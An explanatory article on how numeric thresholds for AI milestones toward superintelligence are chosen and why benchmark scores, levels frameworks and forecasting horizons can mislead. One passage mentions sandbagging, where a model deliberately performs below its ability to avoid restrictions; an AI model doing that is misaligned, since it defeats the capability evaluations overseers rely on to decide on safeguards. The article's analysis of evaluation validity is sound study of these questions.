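# Numeric milestones on the way to superintelligence: how the thresholds are chosen and why they can mislead

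## What is a numeric capability milestone?

A numeric capability milestone is a stage in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) that counts as reached when a measured quantity passes a stated value. The quantity may be a test score, the length of the tasks a system can finish, the speed or price of its work, or a rate of growth. Forecasters use these milestones to estimate when AI will reach successive stages between present systems and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work. AI companies use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and to tell the public what a model can do.

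A simple example is the statement that an AI system programs at the level of an expert if it scores 90% on a coding test. The target claim is what people want to know, here that the system programs at expert level. Nobody can measure that directly, so testers measure a proxy, in this case accuracy, the share of the test's problems that the system gets right. The threshold is the value of the proxy at which the milestone counts as reached, here 90%. The test conditions are whatever the tester fixes, such as the system's tools, time and budget, the number of attempts it gets and what counts as a correct answer.

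A numeric milestone relies on the inference that a system has the capability if its score reaches the threshold under the specified conditions. This inference is easy to overlook. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report results on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) as if the results were the capability, for example by treating a good score on mathematics problems as a general ability to reason mathematically.

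With a real coding test, the step is a long one. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems, so 90% means 450 solved. For each problem, the system receives a real bug report from a public software project, along with the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the change must pass two groups of hidden tests, one that failed on the broken code and one that already passed. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the content as mostly simple bugs in twelve popular Python projects. Expert programmers fix such bugs, but they also design systems and work in code that nobody outside their company has seen.

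The test conditions can matter as much as the content. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and prompts) and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It would therefore meet a 90% threshold only with the second harness.

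### Two ways the inference can fail

A system can pass without having the capability, and it can have the capability without passing. SWE-bench Verified offers good evidence of both.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR looked for the first error by having four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, review 296 AI-written changes for three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. Their judgments were noisy. They accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had adopted, so METR rescaled the results to count 68% as full marks. Even so, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected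 changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

Whether these are false passes depends on the claim being tested. The results count against the claim that the systems write code a project would accept as submitted, but they don't settle whether the systems could write acceptable code with a reviewer's help. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments, and METR says it has not shown a limit on what the systems can do. The newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

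A model can also pass a problem falsely by simply remembering the solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for certain tasks, so they had evidently seen some of the problems in training. One problem is nearly impossible to pass without using a parameter that its description does not require, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes which version introduced that parameter.

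The same post documents the opposite error. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details of one particular solution. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function a different name fails. Other tests check for repairs that the description does not mention.

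OpenAI considers 59.4% of the 138 audited problems, or 82, extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. That leaves 418 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 83.6%, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. A system that reaches the 90% milestone must therefore pass at least 32 of the flawed problems. A solver might pass some of these by luck or a good guess, but a system that remembers the original repair has a large advantage on them. Raising a threshold is the usual way to reduce false passes, but above about 84% on this benchmark, a higher threshold starts to favor systems that remember the repairs.

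OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) reports further faults in coding benchmarks and attributes them to the source material. Programmers wrote the bug reports and tests for colleagues they could talk to, often at length, and a test written to check one specific change is a poor general standard.

Even a test with sound questions can understate a system's capability. A poor harness can hold the system back. The system may also perform below its ability, perhaps to avoid restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour sandbagging.

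### Other proxies, and what makes one valid

Accuracy is the most familiar proxy, but it cannot exceed 100%. A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Many milestones use quantities without this ceiling. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of known length. Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework, which the introductory site AISafety.info summarises, also measures tasks by how long they take people. A "1-second AGI" can do most things that take a person one second, while a "1-month AGI" can develop a new app. If time horizons grow exponentially, researchers can summarise the growth by its doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double.

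Latency is the delay between a request and the response. A threshold on latency or cost per task sets how fast or cheaply a system must work, but not how good the work must be.

A scaling law is a fitted relation between what goes into a system, such as computing power, and how well the system performs. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that, in the standard case, researchers predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) as a power of the computing power used in training. The formula is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, a is a constant, and the scaling exponent b determines how steeply the loss falls. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Scaling laws give precise figures for loss, but they are not enough on their own to work out what an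 11% cut would let a person do with the model.

Any of these quantities might fail to track the capability in the target claim. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and they call the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales. Length has a definite metric but "programming ability" does not, so a benchmark can only measure it indirectly.

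Part of the difficulty arises before anyone writes a test question. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates the broad background concept from a systematised concept, which is an explicit statement of what the tester takes the background concept to mean. The measuring instrument and the individual measurements come after that. In the coding case, "programs like an expert" is a background concept. "Repairs reported bugs in unfamiliar code, to a standard that the project's maintainers accept" would be a systematised one, and writing it down would have shown the tester that automated tests check only part of it. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument.

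### AGI and superintelligence

Target claims about the highest capability levels are the vaguest. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but people disagree about the exact threshold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, set it at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things their makers had not trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need.

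The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology to that year so that the experts can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. The AI must reliably beat these experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

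That is hundreds of thousands of expert-years against one year of machine work. The description contains numbers, but nobody can assemble the experts and run the contest, so it has no proxy and is not a numeric milestone. Genewein and colleagues do not present it as one. They say it is an unsolved problem to measure general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite benchmark. They also see little need for a sharp line, because they think of intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are two regions a good distance apart.

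### Why people want numbers anyway

If ability is a continuum, any line across it is partly arbitrary, but without a line, no observation can show that a claim about AGI's arrival is wrong. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had been achieved. At about the same time Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, put himself at "70 to 80% there", as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the premise that AGI was close. By September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman thought that "we're there", and Huang had announced AGI's arrival again. The AGI Society points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold.

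Brockman's percentage also shows that a number alone is not enough, since 70% of an unspecified scale measures nothing. Huang's March claim came closer to a measurable milestone. The podcast's host had proposed a test, an AI able to start and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money* (2026) reports Huang's reply that the host had said a billion but had not said "forever". On that reading, a company that was briefly worth that much would pass. The dispute continued despite the numeric threshold because the test did not specify how long the company had to last. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had meanwhile published a test that a system can fail, in which it must complete at least eight of ten very different tasks to provide strong evidence of generality.

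Forecasters need this kind of precision because people must eventually be able to judge whether a forecast was right. If the forecast is "AI will program like an expert by 2028," two honest people could still disagree in 2029 about who was right. Forecasting that "a system will score 90% on this test, with these tools, by 2028" avoids that disagreement. Once enough forecasts like this have been settled, anyone can check whose forecasts deserve trust.

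Safety rules need a trigger for similar reasons. Bengio and colleagues define if-then commitments as agreements or regulations that require particular actions when stated conditions are met. A company that has promised to add protections once a model becomes "dangerous" can always conclude that the model is not dangerous yet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Most companies are worried about risk but tie the trigger to capability because, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capability is easier to evaluate. The test score therefore stands in for capability, which itself stands in for risk.

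### Which error costs most

A threshold can be used to forecast a date, trigger a safeguard or announce an achievement, and one number is often used for all three. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) finds the same benchmark scores in press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings. SWE-bench Verified was a standard figure in model releases, and OpenAI also adapted it for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and forecasting dangerous capabilities. But which kind of error is acceptable depends on how the threshold is used.

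In forecasting, the most harmful error is usually a model passing the milestone without having the capability it is meant to indicate. The question resolves "yes" and the forecaster gets credit, but everyone who read the date as the arrival of expert programmers has planned for the wrong year. To give a rough scale, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, or 12 points a year. At that pace, a 24-point lag between passing tests and satisfying maintainers would make the date two years too early. Forecasters can correct for a constant lag once someone has measured it, but a growing lag would distort the whole trend. METR found weak evidence that the lag is growing: acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, though the difference can't be distinguished from noise when only the leading models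 of each period are counted.

When a milestone serves as a safeguard, the dangerous error is to miss a capability the system has. Developers rely here on rule-out tests, which a system must fail before its developer may conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability. As long as the system fails, the developer can argue that it is too weak to do severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that once a system crosses the threshold, such inability arguments no longer justify deployment by themselves. The argument is only as good as the effort to draw out the system's best performance. A false alarm wastes money and time, but a miss can put a dangerous system into use without protection. A test that rejects correct answers is therefore a hazard in a safeguard, though only a nuisance in forecasting, and inflated scores err on the safe side.

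When a milestone is used in an announcement, it is better for the test to miss a capability than to report one the model lacks. If a company's model can program at an expert level and the test fails to show it, the company loses some publicity and can run a better test next month. If the test wrongly shows expert-level ability, customers and investors pay for the mistake. The company chose the test, and often the harness as well, but it has the least reason to look for such a mistake.

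## What does a fully numeric ladder to superintelligence look like?

Several researchers have tried to replace loose talk of AGI and superintelligence with ladders of levels, each with a numeric condition. The best-known ladder comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so for English writing they are adults who can read and write English fluently. The next level starts at the 99th percentile and is called "Virtuoso" in the original and "Exceptional" in a later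 survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans, and a general system at that level is a superintelligence.

Percentiles are useful because they put a chess rating and an essay grade in the same units, but that doesn't justify drawing the lines at 50, 90 and 99. Morris and colleagues argue for having levels rather than a single endpoint, but they say little about why the levels begin where they do. They expect large-scale job displacement around "Expert AGI", for example, and think many of the most extreme risks would emerge at the top two levels. However, they attach these consequences to lines they have already drawn, and they don't show that displacement would start at the 90th percentile rather than the 70th.

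Generality has no numeric threshold. A general system must reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues decline to fix the share. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave the list of tasks to a future benchmark. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five levels of generality.

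DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about totals. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes giving a system a percentile on each. The human baseline is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, so the 50th percentile is usually easier to reach than it would be among skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is hard to estimate, which affects the top of the older ladder. Even if a system beats all 1,000 people in a study, the next person might beat it, so no sample can establish that it outperforms 100% of humans.

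### Ten abilities at 10% each

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the psychological literature on how to test for it. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adds up an AI's scores on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built by looking for patterns in a century of test results.

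| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

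The stated aim of the equal weights is to prioritise breadth and cover the major areas of cognition. That explains why no single ability should dominate, but not why hearing should count exactly as much as reasoning. Within the abilities, the weights are uneven. Planning is worth 1% of the total and correct English usage 3%.

Since AGI means a score of 100%, the weights don't affect whether a system has reached it, only how far away it seems. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, GPT-5 would score 51% instead of 57%. If that ability were left out, it would score 63%. A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comes from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are well behind current models, so GPT-5's score is a worked example of the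 method, not an estimate of where AI stands now.

A total score can also hide a complete failure. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a system with the same zero could still reach 90% overall.

### Chojecki's ten axes

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) is meant to prevent this kind of compensation. This single-author preprint has no data from real systems, but it puts a formula or a number on almost everything that other ladders leave to judgment. It is named after the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. The levels run from fixed automation (0) through language-model agents (1), self-improving AI (2), "baby AGI" (3) and full AGI (4) to superintelligence (5).

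An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten axes. The table gives the default minimum for levels 2 to 4 and each axis's weight in the overall index.

| Axis | What the raw score measures | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions in a row without human help, up to a cap | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Generality | Share of task families done to a set quality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
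| Planning | Length of the chain of dependent steps, relative to a target | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Memory | Slowness of forgetting, and success at retrieving facts | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools used, and success when their interfaces change | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes the agent makes to itself | above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Sociality | Extra performance from several agents on the same budget | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
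| Embodiment | A robot's reliability, safety and transfer from simulation | optional | optional | optional | 0.5 |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of the probabilities the agent states | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed per dollar, at a set quality | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

Chojecki calls the thresholds defaults that particular fields may tighten, and gives no argument for choosing these values over nearby ones. The text and the table differ in places. At level 4, the text requires parity with human professionals in every task family, but the table requires a generality score of 0.90.

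Some of the measures are carefully built, such as the one for self-revision. Suppose an agent writes itself a new search index and its retrieval score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, a frozen copy of the old system rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the agent gets credit for only 0.04. Chojecki multiplies this by the share of the work the agent did itself, here 0.9, to get 0.036. Dividing by a target gain, 0.10 in the example, gives a raw score of 0.36, which is just short of level 3 if the later conversion leaves it unchanged. But the evaluator chooses the target, and with a target of 0.05, the same improvement would score 0.72 and clear level 4.

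Each raw score is converted to the common scale with two anchors:

score = (raw score − lower anchor) ÷ (upper anchor − lower anchor)

The lower anchor, scored as 0, is a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned agent built on one language model. The upper anchor, scored as 1, is a reference such as an expert team's performance. If the baseline scores 40 on some test and the expert team scores 90, a system with 65 gets (65 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.5. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

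Later in the same paper, however, the upper anchor is a well-educated adult between the 50th and 75th percentiles. If such an adult scores 65, the same system gets 1.0. The change of anchor raises its generality score from one that barely meets the level-3 minimum to the maximum.

The lower anchor can move too. If ordinary agents improve until the baseline is 60, our system's score drops from 0.5 to 0.17 even though the system hasn't changed. Chojecki sensibly requires evaluators to publish the anchors and hold them fixed for a set period. But a ladder to superintelligence would probably have to last through several such periods, and scores from before and after a reset would not be comparable.

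Scores are also capped at expert level, the upper anchor of each axis. A system that far exceeds the expert team gets the same score of 1 as a system that just equals it, so the scale has to use separate tests to measure superhuman performance.

### The composite index and the rate of self-improvement

The overall index is a weighted geometric mean. An ordinary average adds the scores, but a geometric mean multiplies them, after raising each score to the power of its weight, and then takes a root:

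composite = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … )^(1/W)

Here each x is an axis score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. A zero on any axis makes the composite zero. If we combined GPT-5's ten ability scores this way, its total would fall from 57% to 0%.

Consider a software agent that only just meets every level-3 minimum. Without embodiment the weights add up to 9.5, so its composite is

(0.75² × 0.7³ × 0.6 × 0.5² × 0.4^1.5)^(1/9.5) ≈ 0.60

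The same calculation for level 4 is

(0.9³ × 0.85² × 0.8² × 0.7 × 0.6^1.5)^(1/9.5) ≈ 0.79

Chojecki also suggests slightly different weights for software agents, but they change both results by less than 0.01. An ordinary weighted average gives similar results, 0.61 and 0.80, because the choice of mean hardly matters when the scores are fairly close together.

The composite can differ greatly from an ordinary weighted average when an agent's scores are uneven. An agent with 0.95 on eight axes and 0.05 on self-revision has a weighted average of 0.81 but a composite of 0.60. Our minimal level-3 agent has the same composite, although this agent is far below level 3 on self-revision and far above it on every other axis. A composite of 0.60 therefore doesn't determine an agent's level, and the gates have to check each axis separately. Level 2 has no minimum composite, because self-revision only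 has to be above zero. With self-revision at 0.01 and every other axis at its minimum, the composite is 0.24, and it approaches zero as self-revision does.

The scale also includes a self-improvement coefficient, κ (kappa), which is the rise in the composite divided by the resources the agent uses to achieve it, such as computing time, fees for outside services and operators' time. If the composite rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while the agent uses 5 units of resources, κ is 0.03 ÷ 5 = 0.006 per unit. Level 2 requires κ to stay above zero for seven days in at least one domain. Levels 3 and 4 require it to reach a threshold, κ*, in several domains.

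κ* has no default value. Evaluators must publish one before the test, and they must also decide what a unit of resources is. A κ of 0.006 would be remarkable if a unit were one dollar and unimpressive if it were ten million. This leaves a large gap in a numeric ladder, since sustained self-improvement is the main thing that separates the upper levels from today's agents in this scheme. The word "sustained" also needs a time limit. The composite can't exceed 1, so an agent that starts at 0.79 and improves by 0.01 per unit runs out of room after 21 units.

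The gates also include two pass-or-fail tests. For maintenance closure, required at level 2, the agent must keep at least 80% of its original composite score for seven days, without human repairs, while evaluators change the software around it. For expansion closure, which level 3 adds, the agent must find and install a new kind of tool and perform significantly better because of it. Evaluators then remove the tool, and the gain must disappear. These tests are harder to pass by accident than a score threshold because they check where the improvement came from.

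#### The synthetic results

Chojecki illustrates the scale with four invented types of agent and says that the numbers are synthetic. No real system took the tests, and OWA-Bench, the benchmark that would supply the tasks, exists only as a description. The results are still useful for checking how the scale works.

The composite scores don't follow the paper's own formula. The simple automation bot scores zero on self-revision and sociality, and the language-model agent scores zero on self-revision, so both composites should be zero, but the paper gives 0.13 and 0.40. Rounding can't explain this. If the language-model agent's zero were really 0.005, its composite would still be only about 0.21. The other two agents have no zeros, but their composites should be about 0.43 and 0.54 with the default weights, and the paper gives 0.47 and 0.59. An unweighted ordinary average happens to reproduce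 two of the four figures.

The invented self-improving agent meets every level-2 minimum, two of them by only 0.01. The most advanced invented agent, the "Orchestrator", coordinates other agents, and Chojecki describes it as approaching level 3. It meets one of the nine level-3 minimums, the one for tools. The example shows what a report using this scale would look like, but Chojecki chose the inputs, so it can't show whether the thresholds sort real systems sensibly.

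### The gate to superintelligence

To count as a superintelligence on this scale, an agent must meet all of these conditions:

- It beats teams of human experts, or the best automated baseline, by a "superhuman margin" in every family of tasks.
- Its self-improvement is not slowing down in at least 80% of the families and is not slowing much in the rest. This is judged on a transformed scale, where steady gains in the raw index can already count as acceleration.
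- It scores at least 0.9 on sociality, world-model fidelity and economic throughput, and on embodiment if it has a body.
- It scores at least 0.8 on an innovation index, which counts new tools and successful self-revisions per month.
- Its composite is at least two "link steps" above the level-4 composite.

A link step is meant to express that each level is exponentially harder than the one before. In one version, each step divides the shortfall (1 minus the composite) by a constant A. The minimal level-4 agent has a shortfall of about 0.208. If A is 2, two steps divide this by 4 and leave 0.052, so the bar is about 0.95. If A is e (about 2.72), two steps divide it by 7.39 and leave 0.028, so the bar is about 0.97.

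Chojecki uses e in an illustration but leaves the choice of constant open. The first bar allows nearly twice the shortfall of the second, although the two look close together. A second version of the step multiplies the odds, composite ÷ (1 − composite), and gives 0.94 and 0.97 for the same two constants.

The starting point matters as well. If the steps start from a system's own composite when it first reached level 4, and A is 2, a system that got there with 0.79 needs 0.95, and one that got there with 0.90 needs 0.975. If both systems now score 0.96, only the first meets its threshold, because the second had a higher score when it reached level 4.

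The superhuman margin sounds like a large lead, but it is a test of statistical significance. For each family of tasks, the evaluator takes the agent's average lead over the experts and divides it by the standard error of that lead:

margin = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

The suggested threshold is a margin of 2, which roughly means that a lead this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference. Suppose the agent's average lead is 0.02 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04, so the margin is 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5 and the agent fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01, so the margin is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2 and the agent passes, even though it is no better than before.

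In a family of five tasks, the smallest size that Chojecki allows, the average lead would have to be about 0.18. With 10,000 tasks, 0.004 would be enough. This kind of test is right for deciding whether a lead is real. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the one from Genewein and colleagues both require a very large lead over people, and 0.004 is far too small, however certain we are that the lead exists.

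### Does level 3 lead to level 5?

The paper's most ambitious claim is a theorem that a level-3 agent reaches level 4 and then superintelligence after spending a finite amount of resources, and in finite time. Chojecki introduces it as a formal proof of the intuition that, after a good enough "baby AGI", superintelligence is only a matter of time. The theorem has six assumptions:

1. The agent's rate of self-improvement keeps rising in a specified way.
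2. The agent spends resources at no less than some minimum rate.
3. Every axis that is below its next threshold rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
4. The agent keeps passing the two closure tests.
5. It keeps adding tools and revising itself at some positive rate.
6. In every family of tasks, its margin over the experts grows by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until it is superhuman.

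The mathematics is sound, but the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Suppose an agent has a planning score of 0.70 and level 4 requires 0.90. If planning must rise by at least 0.01 per unit of resources until it reaches that level, it will need at most (0.90 − 0.70) ÷ 0.01 = 20 units. If the agent uses at least 2 units a week, that takes at most ten weeks. The proof repeats this calculation for every axis and takes the longest time. The sixth assumption plays the same role for the superhuman margin. Anything that rises by at least a fixed amount per step eventually reaches any fixed target.

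A sceptic about self-improvement would deny this assumption. Suppose that each unit of resources closes 5% of the gap between the agent's planning score and 0.88, because its design or training data allows nothing better. Starting from 0.70, the score reaches about 0.82 after 20 units and keeps rising for as long as the agent spends, but it never reaches the 0.90 needed for level 4. The theorem rules out such an agent by assumption and gives no evidence that real agents would behave differently.

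Another problem with the first assumption is that it requires the rate of self-improvement to keep rising at every later level of spending, even though the composite can't go above 1. An agent that starts with a composite of 0.60 and a κ of 0.012, the figure for the synthetic Orchestrator, would reach 1 within 34 units even if κ stayed constant. No agent can therefore satisfy the assumption as written. It could hold over a limited range of spending, which would be enough if the agent passed every gate within that range, but the theorem would have to include that condition.

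The proof also has a gap at the innovation gate, which requires an innovation index of 0.8. The fifth assumption provides only a positive rate of new tools and revisions, which could be as low as one new tool per decade. The proof contains no step from a positive rate to an index of 0.8, only the statement that the remaining gates are also satisfied. Assuming a high enough rate could close the gap, but then the agent would pass this gate by assumption too.

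Chojecki presents these as sufficient conditions and says that, if they hold, the result is a matter of "calculus plus monotonicity". Listing them makes the intuition easier to test. Someone with a level-3 agent could plot each axis against the resources used and see whether any axis levels off below its next threshold. If planning stalled at 0.88 over a long run, the third assumption would be false for that agent, however quickly its composite had risen before then.

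## How do forecasters choose their thresholds?

Unlike Chojecki, a forecaster who wants a date has to start with something people already measure and then decide what level counts as a milestone. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, explains these choices in unusual detail, so a reader can trace most of its numbers to an argument or, fairly often, a guess.

The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which he thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening.

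### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

The main milestone in the AI 2027 forecast is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it as an AI system that meets these conditions:

- With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
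- The agents can do such tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

The tasks include building experiments but not thinking them up or deciding which to run first. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 agents, each finishing in an hour what takes the company's best engineer 30 hours.

The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Lifland and Jurkovic expect AI companies to spend on automated research when such a system arrives. The definition gives no similar reason for choosing 30 rather than 10 or 100. A 30-fold speed-up in coding would not necessarily make the research 30 times as fast.

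In December 2025 the group moved to a new milestone, the automated coder, which uses neither of the 30s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, meaning that if it arrived today, it would get as much done by itself, on 5% of the project's computing power, as the human coders would without any AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more plainly as the point where the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

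One reader objected that no company faces this choice. Either option might ruin the company, so two people who disagree about whether the milestone has arrived can't settle it by watching what happens. There is also a wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already let them go because they weren't worth their pay. In reply, the AI Futures Project conceded these weaknesses and asked, "got a better idea?" All the alternatives it had considered seemed worse to it. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. This spending is observable, but it could fall as AI gets cheaper, even while AI takes over more of the work.

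### The required time horizon

The forecasters date each milestone using METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. They start from a current system's horizon, guess the horizon at which a system would reach the milestone, and count the doublings in between.

The starting point in early 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a horizon of 10 years of work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting point. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic required 1.5 months, or about 250 hours. Both put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

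| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

These figures leave out the rest of the forecast, such as AI's help with its own development, but they show how the requirement affects the date. Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements are met more than two years apart if every doubling takes the same time, but only about eight months apart if each doubling is shorter than the last. If the doublings keep shrinking at the same rate, even infinitely many of them take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so no requirement, however long, can push the date back further than that. The choice of threshold therefore matters little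 to a forecaster who is confident of superexponential growth.

Errors elsewhere in a forecast can also change the result more than the choice of threshold does. Lifland's simulation first gave a median of August 2027. A month later he revised it to February 2029, mostly because the first version had underestimated diminishing returns to research.

#### Why ten years, or six weeks?

Lifland thinks an AI that can fairly consistently finish real coding jobs that take the best humans six months should be able to automate large projects, and he considers anything under a week very unlikely to be enough. He raises the threshold from six months to ten years for METR's test tasks because they differ from real work. The tests give clearer feedback than a workplace does. The people whose times METR recorded were competent but not the best, not always experts, and new to the code. On issues in METR's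 own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Some of the tests are also unrealistically strict, which partly offsets these differences.

The resulting factor of 20 is a judgment, and Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. The upper end is so high because he thinks a system might need a 1,200-year horizon on METR's tests before it could handle a few months of real work.

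Jurkovic argues for a shorter requirement. The people who took METR's tests had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's measure, so AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks once it reaches a similar horizon. But the low human figure is weak support for this. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes it to people's unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

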